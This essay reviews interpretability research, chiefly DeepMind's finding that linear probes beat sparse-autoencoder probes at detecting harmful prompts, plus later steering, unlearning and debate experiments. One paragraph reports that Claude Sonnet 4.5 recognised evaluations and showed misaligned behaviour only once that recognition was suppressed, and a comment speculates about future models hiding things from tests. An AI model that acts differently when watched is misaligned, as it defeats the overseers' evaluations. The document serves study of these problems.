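Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *t* so that the score *s* should be high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Researchers also call this a *dense* probe because nearly all the weights are nonzero.

A *k-sparse SAE probe* replaces the activations with latents and uses only *k* of them. If *I* is the chosen set of *k* latents, the score is

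*s*(*x*) = *t* + Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the latents *i* in *I*

With *k* = 1, the probe is a single latent and a cutoff. To choose the latents, the team worked out the average of each one on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts, and kept the *k* with the largest difference:

Δᵢ = |average of *f*ᵢ on harmful prompts − average of *f*ᵢ on harmless prompts|

The team also tried a selection method that penalizes large weights until only about *k* latents remain, and it worked about equally well.

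A model computes activations for each word in a prompt. The team mostly took the highest value each feature reached anywhere in the prompt. Using only the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn worked almost as well, perhaps because the model had already gathered the relevant information there. Probes were most reliable at layer 20, roughly the middle of the model.

Smith and colleagues predicted that the dense linear probe would perform better on data similar to its training data, since it trains directly on the labels, and that sparse probes might do better out of distribution. A dense probe can use many weak cues that correlate with harmful prompts only in the training data. A probe limited to a few latents could use fewer of these cues, and would have to rely on concepts such as danger or violence if those were what the latents represented. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues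 (2023) had made a similar argument in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, where they built sparse probes from individual neurons.

The team compared the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

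AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff for flagging a prompt, which makes comparisons fair, but it doesn't show a developer how many harmless prompts a service would have to flag to catch attacks. An AUROC of 0.999 could mean that every harmful prompt ranks just below the most suspicious 0.1% of harmless ones. A service with a million harmless prompts a day would then have to flag at least a thousand of them to catch any attack.

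### What the probes scored

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. The table also shows how much performance the team lost by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, *x̂*, instead of on the activations.

| Measurement | Training data | New data of the same kind | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe on activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss from probing the reconstruction, original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
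| Loss from probing the reconstruction, finetuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Single latents did much worse and couldn't even fit the training data. The best latent came close to the linear probe in some cases, but only after the team trained the SAEs further on chat data.

Larger sets of latents did well on familiar prompts, though it is a little unclear how many were needed. Smith and colleagues say in their introduction that sparse probes fit the training data with about 20 latents, but in the results section they say that five or more close most of the gap, usually leaving a small one. They may have used a stricter standard in the introduction. The sparse probes lost more of their accuracy on out-of-distribution prompts than the linear probe did, which is the opposite of what the team had predicted.

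The reconstruction results help to explain this. A probe on the reconstruction can use every latent, so a limit on the number of latents can't have caused its lower score. The SAE must have lost useful information. If the losses in the table are in AUROC, like the other scores, then probing the original SAE's reconstruction gave about 0.95 on OOD prompts. That would mean the probe ranked about one in 20 pairs of positive and negative prompts in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for a probe on the activations.

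An SAE can do this while rebuilding the activations quite accurately. The score on the original activations is the score on the reconstruction plus whatever the same weights give on the leftover error:

*w*·*x* = *w*·*x̂* + *w*·(*x* − *x̂*)

Training keeps the SAE's overall reconstruction error small, regardless of the error's direction. The SAE can therefore drop signs of harmful intent if omitting them adds little to the total error. Performance fell only slightly on familiar data, which suggests that the SAE kept enough information to classify prompts like those in training but lost some that would have helped with other prompts.

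The team checked whether bad SAEs could explain the result. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary documents formatted as user messages, without any of the model's own replies, so they might have lacked latents for things that come up only in conversation. The team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also finetuned the old ones, giving them a shorter round of extra training. Both approaches helped about equally, but finetuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

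The result is much firmer than Redwood's because the linear probe showed that the information was in the activations, and the team had made a serious attempt to repair the SAEs. But the evidence covers only one concept in one model. The 3,850 OOD prompts also share a small number of sources and jailbreaks, so they are less varied than one might expect from a set that large.

Another limitation of the test was that the linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could have beaten it by at most 0.001. The test could show that SAE probes were worse, but it could hardly show that they were better. Redwood's test on ordinary stories had the same problem. A harder task, on which the linear probe scored 0.9, would have allowed an SAE probe to beat it by up to 0.1.

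### Four possible explanations

Both kinds of probe were nearly perfect on new prompts of the kind they were trained on, so neither had merely memorized its training data. Smith and colleagues concluded that the difference came from the patterns the probes had learned. The SAE probes seem to have relied more on *spurious correlations*, which identify harmful prompts only in a particular dataset, than on patterns that work everywhere. The team offered four possible reasons for this.

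| What may have gone wrong | What it would mean for SAEs |
|---|---|
| "Harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, so even a perfect SAE would have no short formula for it | Possibly a fundamental problem with the method |
| The right concepts exist in the model, but the SAE's latents capture them poorly | Better training might fix it |
| The dictionary lacks some of the necessary directions | Better training might fix it |
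| The dictionary represents spurious patterns just as well as real ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones | Removing the misleading latents might fix it |

Only the first explanation would count against the method itself, and the team allowed for a milder version even of that one. Harmful intent may just be a vague idea that depends on the values of whoever labels the data. But Smith and colleagues noted that this would make it surprising that a linear probe trained on some people's labels did so well on prompts from other collections. They guessed that several of the explanations were true at once.

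The reconstruction results support the idea of missing directions, since a probe with access to the whole dictionary still lost accuracy, but they don't rule out the other explanations. Kantamneni and colleagues found a clear example of a latent that captures a concept poorly. It appeared to stand for living rooms and identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations the AUROC dropped to 0.64, because the latent didn't respond to the French words. Anyone who had seen only English examples would have labelled it "living rooms" and trusted it too much.

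Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing misleading latents. On three tasks where SAE probes had done badly out of distribution, they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two of the tasks, going from eight latents to one raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the out-of-distribution losses, so spurious latents were probably not the main problem on those tasks. The DeepMind team had already removed some spurious patterns from its data, which helped both kinds of probe.

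A reader of the DeepMind post thought the comparison was unfair to SAEs because the labels reflect what people consider harmful, and the model may represent harmfulness slightly differently. An SAE that captured the model's representation perfectly would then score lower because of that difference. The reader suggested predicting something the model does instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

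That would better test whether latents are the model's own concepts. But a developer who wants to block harmful requests needs the human concept, which the linear probe found. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues were also much less sure of the test's premise, that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. If that premise is wrong, the failure still shows that SAEs are a poor choice for this job, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of their dictionaries.

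### The flaw the latents exposed

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data for an early version of the experiment. One of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that some of the harmless Alpaca prompts were questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting question marks rather than harm. The two sets also had other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

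The team made the formatting of the two datasets match before the final comparison. This helped the linear probe, which would otherwise presumably have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on out-of-distribution prompts. The SAEs had therefore improved the score of the linear probe, which outperformed them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, but they don't report a score for a linear probe trained on the uncorrected data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

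The DeepMind team weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, short of reading through the data by hand. But linear probes can find this kind of flaw. Kantamneni and colleagues had a dataset of human and AI writing in which a latent that responded to punctuation was suspiciously good at telling the two apart. The AI texts usually ended in a period, while the human ones more often ended in a space. The researchers later ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million words and word pieces of general text, and it too was most active on punctuation, which would have revealed the flaw.

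SAEs still have a practical advantage here because their latents already exist, often with descriptions, so checking a new dataset takes little work. The SAE can come from a different model than the one a developer plans to train, because the flaw is in the data. A team could use Gemma's SAEs to inspect a dataset meant for a much larger model.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritizing fundamental SAE research, which aims to understand and improve SAEs, "for the moment". They said they were not committing to abandoning SAEs, did not consider them useless, and thought some other people should keep working on them. They would keep using SAEs where they seemed helpful, particularly for exploring a model's unexplained behavior. They said they might return to the research if someone made real progress on the main flaws or if they found an especially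 promising direction themselves.

The Google DeepMind team no longer expected that a little extra work would make models easy to understand, and they suspected that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. They recommended that researchers who continued working on SAEs focus less on small gains in reconstruction and sparsity, and more on finding out what limits SAEs in practical tasks. The team planned to study how a model changes between versions, interpret models that researchers had trained to deceive, and look at models that reason at length before they answer.

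They also came away impressed by linear probes, which they thought developers could already use as a cheap way to watch for unsafe behavior.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful-intent experiment was not enough on its own to justify the change. They also cite disappointing results from parallel studies of probing, removing knowledge from models, and steering their behavior. The probing study was not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan had co-written it. Sam Marks doubted that sparse probing tests what people had hoped for from SAEs. Nanda replied that the harmful-intent experiment was just one factor, though "a more emotionally salient one", and that the team disagreed about how much weight it deserved.

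The post doesn't say how much time or labor the project took. The team kept to its new direction, and by December 2025 it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer models, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

### What a paper would probably have left out

Much of the March 2025 post describes ways of training SAEs that the team had tried and was not going to pursue. A paper about the experiment might have contained little beyond the comparison of probes.

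The team tested several ways of finetuning SAEs on chat data, starting from SAEs for the base model and from SAEs for the chat model. It stopped the original training early to keep the total amount of training the same. It also reset some latents at random, in case all of them were already in use and could not adapt to chat, and added the probe's own training prompts to the mix. None of these changes made a clear difference to the probes, though the team wondered whether its test was too noisy to detect one. It recommended finetuning an existing SAE on a little chat data, the option that takes the least compute. Knowing this could save another group weeks, but the result would be hard to publish by itself.

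The post also proposes changing how researchers measure whether latents are interpretable. The usual method has a language model write a description of each latent, checks how well the description predicts when the latent will be active, and averages the scores. Smith and colleagues object that this gives a latent active on half of all words the same weight as one that is rarely active. They recommend weighting each score by how often the latent is active.

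The plain average can differ greatly from the average weighted by how often each latent is active. Suppose an SAE has 990 rare latents, each active on 0.1% of words and scoring 0.9, and ten common latents, each active on half of all words and scoring 0.1. The plain average is 0.89, but the weighted average is 0.23, which is closer to what someone would find by looking up the active latents for an ordinary sentence.

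Latents that activate very often were a known weakness of the team's SAEs. In 2024 Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs have relatively many latents that are active on more than 10% of words and word pieces, and that these latents are often hard to interpret. They expected that changing the loss could fix this. The 2025 post explains why the problem arises and reports an attempt to fix it.

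Let *p*ᵢ be the fraction of the text on which latent *i* is active. The average number of active latents is then the sum of all the *p*ᵢ, so the standard penalty is λΣ*p*ᵢ. It depends only on the total. Two latents that are each active 10% of the time cost the same as one active 19% of the time and one active 1% of the time. The team added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

λΣ(*p*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ²/*p*₀)

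The constant *p*₀ sets the frequency at which the new term starts to dominate. With *p*₀ = 0.1, the two evenly matched latents together receive a penalty of 0.40λ and the uneven pair receives about 0.56λ, so training now discourages the very common latent. The penalty on rare latents is almost the same as before.

The penalty largely eliminated the very common latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Frequency-weighted interpretability scores stayed about the same or improved. But the team was not sure that the new SAEs were better. The common latents might have represented something real that nobody had interpreted, or the penalty might just have split each of them into several rarer latents that were equally obscure. The team hadn't tested the new SAEs on probing or steering.

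This part of the post was published with two "TODO" notes where links should have gone. When a reader questioned the reasoning behind the penalty, one of the researchers agreed that the penalty might well be making things worse. The researcher wrote that the team would probably have checked it further if they had been continuing with SAEs, but thought it better to release the idea than not.

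## What followed the sparse autoencoder report

In their March 2025 report, Smith and colleagues relied on parallel studies as well as their own experiment, so it is hard to tell how much effect the report itself had. Readers soon argued about what the evidence showed, first on X and then in the comments under the post.

### Whether the experiment tested the right thing

Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, thought people were drawing the wrong lesson. He expected that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts people understand, with nothing missing, a probe limited to a few of those latents might still do no better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a handful of sensible concepts, and that hypothesis could be false however good the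 SAE was.

Marks also thought that if a linear probe used only to sort prompts beats an SAE, that is a reason to think interpretability as a whole is less needed. His reason was that using a probe this way, without studying the direction it has learned, isn't interpreting the model. He applied the same reasoning to his own team's work, in which they had hidden a goal in a model and challenged other researchers to find it. Searching the training data by meaning had proved a good way to find the goal.

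Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because problems had accumulated. SAEs had failed on several practical tasks, researchers kept finding new defects in them, and most of the successes looked niche or contrived. He argued that finding uses for SAEs should not have been so hard if they were as good as people had hoped. He also took the size of the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

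Marks is right that low scores for sparse probes don't show that a dictionary is bad, but his objection doesn't apply to the accuracy the team lost when it probed the full reconstruction. Nanda is right about the decision, because a team planning its next year needs to know whether a tool helps, even if nobody can explain why it doesn't. But several failures are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes.

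Marks also described a test he would consider fair, in which someone reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. His group had used this approach to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's occupations from short biographies. They did so without any labelled data that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks granted that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expected interpretability to help wherever nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted behavior. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up much if developers put serious effort into creating the data.

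### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest of the parallel studies. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Since SAEs seemed most likely to help where ordinary probes perform poorly, the researchers also made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one of the answers rare, flipping up to half the training labels, or testing the probes on altered text such as translations.

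The researchers wanted to know whether someone who already had good tools would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each task, they tried five ordinary methods, chose the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. Choosing on validation data guards against trying many SAEs on the test data and reporting the luckiest.

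With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAEs also gave no meaningful advantage when data was scarce or unbalanced. When the labels were noisy or the test data was altered, validation scores were no longer a good way to choose a probe, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe. The SAE probe didn't help with noisy labels, and it often did worse on altered text.

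The researchers admitted in a companion post that weak baselines had misled them, and the paper contains a good example. Their probes at first used only the activations at the last word of a text, and SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. When the team let SAE probes use the highest value each latent reached anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6%, but the baselines were still limited to the last word. The team could have stopped there and reported that SAEs win on about a fifth of tasks. Instead, they added a baseline that could also draw on the whole text, and SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time.

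The comparison may still have favored the baselines a little. All the probes used the same layer of the model, which the team chose because the baselines did best there. A reader of the companion post pointed out that some concepts might be easier for an SAE to pick out at another layer. The reply was that the point was fair in principle but unlikely to make a big difference.

SAEs also had one interesting success, on a standard collection of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels, and on those sentences a single SAE latent agreed with the vote more often than a linear probe did. The latent may have repeated fewer labeling mistakes because an SAE learns without labels.

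### Steering a model and making it forget

Researchers can also use an SAE to *steer* a model, which means changing its activations while it writes to move its answers towards a concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, *AxBench*, using two sizes of Gemma 2. They took concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. Each method had to detect the concept in a text and get the model to include it in an answer to an unrelated instruction.

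A language model gave each steered answer between 0 and 2 points for including the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" until the text becomes incoherent.

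One of the baselines, *difference in means*, needs almost no training. It averages the activations on examples with the concept, subtracts the average on examples without it, and uses the result as the direction for the concept. These are average scores over both models:

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
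| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs were much worse than prompting at steering. For detection, though, much of their weakness came from the automatically generated descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The linear probe did very well at detection but worse than the SAE at steering. DeepMind's finding that linear probes beat SAEs therefore holds for recognizing a concept and shouldn't be generalized to every use of a direction.

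Other researchers have since improved the SAE scores. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that most of the gap closes if researchers choose latents by their effect on the model's output instead of by the text that activates them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents using the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several of these sites, their scores roughly matched those Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, but were still below those for prompting.

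That comparison favors SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier study, which had used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with their simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. They also kept only the 50 best matches between latents and labels. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but a developer with a particular concept in mind may not find a good latent for it.

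*Unlearning* means removing knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) attempted this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For one model, that left 172 of 1,273 questions.

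Setting a biology latent to zero had no noticeable effect. To get an effect, the researchers had to set it to a negative value whenever it became active, which pushed the activations away from the concept. In one test, they did this to a latent for natural selection and adaptation, and the model's answer to a question about bats and antibiotic resistance switched from correct to wrong with more than 99% probability.

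Farrell and colleagues compared their SAE method with an existing one that finetunes the model, and found that both could remove a similar amount of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but seemed to do less to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. These results are more mixed than the March report's brief reference to "negative results" suggests. Farrell and colleagues still concluded that either the SAEs or the way of using them would have to change a lot. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, also from March 2025, has a more favorable verdict in its title.

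Probing, steering and unlearning are quite different tasks, so the three studies' broad agreement carries some weight, but the studies are not fully independent. The probing paper shared two authors with the March report, and the unlearning paper shared one, Arthur Conmy. The main comparisons in all three used the Gemma Scope collection of SAEs, so a defect in it could have worsened the SAE results each time. The probing study partly addresses this concern, because its authors repeated their core results on Llama with SAEs from another group.

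### Testing SAEs against known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data because there was no known list of true concepts to check them against. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by summing about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active, and checked how many of the original directions each SAE had found.

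They measured reconstruction by *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the data that the SAE reproduces:

1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − mean of *x*‖²)

When some features were much more common than others, as researchers believe is true in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than always guessing the average. But three of them, including JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them very common ones.

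The exception was TopK, which allows a fixed number of latents to be active on each input. It recovered 43% of the features, and 99.9% in an easier version where all the features were equally common. In that version, BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of inputs rather than to each input, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK result shows that the features were recoverable, at least in the easier version, and suggests that some SAE failures come from training. Real features also tend to occur together, unlike these artificial ones, so the percentages can't be applied to Gemma.

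Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while preventing parts of the SAEs from learning properly. In the version that did best, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's output about a fact.

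Calling that version "random" is a slight overstatement, because each direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison, and scores for targeted changes fell from a little over 0.7 to about 0.6. Probing scores barely fell, and in one setting the best single latent scored 0.70 whether its direction was random or learned. A dictionary with 73,728 latents is likely to contain one that happens to match almost any topic. This supports Marks's complaint, since a probing score that random directions can match is weak evidence of how well an SAE has decomposed a model.

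Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticize how the field evaluates SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Other researchers also examined SAE evaluation in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). They trained 35 SAEs on artificial data and added three deliberately damaged ones and one perfect one for comparison.

### The team's harsher judgement in December 2025

In March the Google DeepMind team had mostly criticized SAEs, but by December it was also criticizing its own methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it measured progress by how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations with a given number of latents. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was never likely, and nobody knew what a smaller but still substantial error meant, or how small it had to be before an SAE became useful.

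The team thinks it would have learned much faster in 2024 by working on practical tasks, but this can't be tested. Its complaint about the measure has better support, because Korznikov and colleagues later found very poor recovery of features despite high explained variance. Kantamneni and colleagues had also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that the newer ones were not significantly better for probing.

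The team concluded from this that researchers should tie each project to a *proxy task*, an objectively scored task on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal nobody can test yet. It advises researchers to ask whether success on a task would convince them that they were closer to the goal, and then to try the simplest methods first. It also suggests limiting open-ended exploration to perhaps two weeks, then looking for a task that can confirm any findings.

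The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a 0% rate of misaligned behavior on the company's tests, partly because it had become good at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, though the DeepMind team says it would have expected them to help with this sort of abstract concept. The team also notes that the subtracted direction might have contained something that itself caused misbehavior, but doubts it.

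From such cases, Google DeepMind concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know which concept they want should build a dataset for it and use a simpler tool. The team mentions one partial exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though simpler tools still did better when all the data was in English.

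The case for using simpler tools for detection is strong, but the case for using SAEs for discovery rests more on examples, such as the finding that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person. It is seldom clear whether researchers could have found the same thing as quickly another way, so by the team's own standard, discovery needs baselines too. Marks's hidden-goal exercise did include a comparison, and searching the training data did well. One of Nanda's colleagues had already commented under the March report that it was unclear whether SAEs were better than alternatives at suggesting hypotheses.

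### Objections to proxy tasks

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from the most important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to have an impact within ten years. Ngo also worried that much safety research no longer tries to solve the central problem, though he later clarified that he mainly meant other parts of the field.

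Rohin Shah, who had signed the March report, answered that most progress comes from incremental work, and that many people sincerely believe such work can greatly reduce the risks from AI. The DeepMind team concedes that it may be giving up some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how many. It would like some researchers to keep following their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. David Bau, an interpretability researcher who had given feedback on a draft, published a reply called *In Defense of Curiosity*.

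A more awkward objection comes from Lindsey, whose work supplied the main example of the rule even though his group doesn't really follow it. He told the DeepMind team that objective tasks are useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during research, and that he is wary of focusing on them too much. His group tends to start with an interesting behavior and try everything until it understands it. The DeepMind team replied that Lindsey's group is unusually good at this, and that most readers shouldn't expect to do as well without more guardrails. That may be sound advice for a new researcher.

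Another commenter questioned the team's preference for studying problems that today's models already have. The commenter argued that methods that work on current models could fail on future ones, which may know that they are being tested and try to hide things. The commenter would rather train a model to have the defence expected in future models and then see which methods still work. Nanda was happy to use such models to test one narrow prediction, but doubted that exploring them freely would reveal much about real systems.

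The team warns that people can improve on a proxy without getting closer to the goal. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on an easy benchmark and miss serious deception.

The rule also doesn't address what failure would mean. The SAE experiment meets the rule, because success at detecting harmful intent would have been convincing, but by Marks's argument even a perfect SAE might have failed. Researchers who are thinking of abandoning a method because of its results on a proxy task need to consider both what success would show and what failure would show.

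### What happened to SAEs and probes

The DeepMind team continued some work on SAEs after its March decision, which had left room for further use of them. On December 22, 2025, it announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its 2024 SAE collection.

Meanwhile, Google added probes to live versions of Gemini, its main AI model, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The March report had recommended this kind of monitoring, which takes little compute. But probes had long been a standard tool, and Google might well have adopted them without the report.

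Anthropic continued to work with a related kind of dictionary, the *cross-layer transcoder*, and published work on it within days of the March report. These transcoders use sparse latents to imitate the computation that turns one set of activations into another, whereas sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations themselves. The DeepMind team later credited the transcoders with revealing that a model was planning ahead. Lindsey's team still used dictionary features in its investigations, along with probes, steering and prompts.

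Academic research on SAEs continued through 2026, much of it about how to pick latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behavior are often not the best ones for producing it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the number and closeness of similar directions around a latent partly predict how strongly researchers will have to steer with it to get a response. The prediction was weaker in deeper layers. On one model, these measures predicted which latents would respond at all, but not which of those would respond most easily.

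### How much of this was due to the report

The DeepMind team changed direction because of its experiments and explained the change in the March report. Some other researchers had done so earlier. One commenter on the December post had written almost a year before about leaving mechanistic interpretability for more practical work. Another researcher, who commented on the March report, had turned to other subjects after early experiments on SAEs. The unlearning, steering and probing papers had all come out by February 2025, so anyone following the field already had reasons to doubt SAEs.

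The report added a public decision by a leading team that had invested heavily in SAEs. LessWrong's editors promoted the post to a wider audience and praised it for combining negative results with a measured change of mind. The report probably influenced what some people chose to work on, but there is no count of how many changed projects because of it.

The DeepMind report seems to have influenced later papers less than *AxBench* did. Korznikov and colleagues cite both as reasons for their sanity checks, but Jørgensen and Hansen wrote their paper as a partial rebuttal of *AxBench* and don't cite the DeepMind report. Wu and colleagues had released the data and code for *AxBench*, so anyone with a better way to choose latents could try to beat their scores. The DeepMind report's harmful-intent test was harder to reuse because some of its out-of-distribution prompts came from an internal Google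 dataset.

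## OpenAI's write-ups of its debate experiments

OpenAI tested debate on people, whereas Redwood and DeepMind tested their methods on language models. In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI's researchers had pairs of people argue about physics problems, with one person in each pair defending a wrong answer. They wanted to find rules under which the honest debater would nearly always win. They published two accounts of the work. Theorists were still working in late 2026 on the problem that had stopped the researchers.

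### The hope behind debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AIs on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two AIs take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The AIs learn by playing this zero-sum game against each other.

Debate rests on the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth, because an honest debater can lead the judge to the exact point where a dishonest argument fails. Suppose an argument has ten parts, each resting on ten smaller claims, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, more than a judge could read. But if each round moves down to one disputed claim, the debaters reach the bottom in six rounds, and the judge has to decide only one small claim.

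Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from the theory of computation. They modelled the judge as a program with limited time and showed that perfect debaters could lead it to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class includes many problems that such a judge could not solve alone. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

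### Physics questions and human judges

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, is the first account and covers the second half of 2019. A physicist paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson has little reason to get them right, and the team expected the same problem with an AI that knows more physics than its judges. Rules that made human experts answer honestly might also work for AIs.

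The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader must work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The team needed questions whose answers the debaters understood well but which judges found confusing. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could explain it.

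The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They also said that a negative result would ideally be a clearly stated problem showing why debate can't work for some class of questions, or at least a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably won.

### The rules and the ways around them

At first the debaters wrote freely in turns of up to 350 characters, and the judges were workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

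The dishonest debaters often got away with evasion. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. The other side pretended not to understand and asked a question of its own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had addressed.

The team therefore switched to *recursive* debates, which made it harder to change the subject. Each side supported its position with two to four short claims and could object to the other side's claims. The next round covered only one disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

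The 250-character limit on arguments made ambiguity a bigger problem because the debaters couldn't define their terms properly. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more, but the total displacement needn't rise. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

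The team's answer was *cross-examination*, which lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the ambiguous statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion about spilling. If it says the term means ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If the copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

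The team could not save a copy of a human debater, so it needed substitutes. One was to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side. Another was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question.

In the second account, from December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, list several more problems and the rules that dealt with them:

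| What the dishonest debater could do | Rule added in reply |
|---|---|
| Make claims that are each true but misleading together | The next round can be about whether the claims support the answer |
| Return to the same question again and again, so that the debate never ends | Choosing what to debate next costs a few points |
| Sound more certain than the evidence allows | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities |
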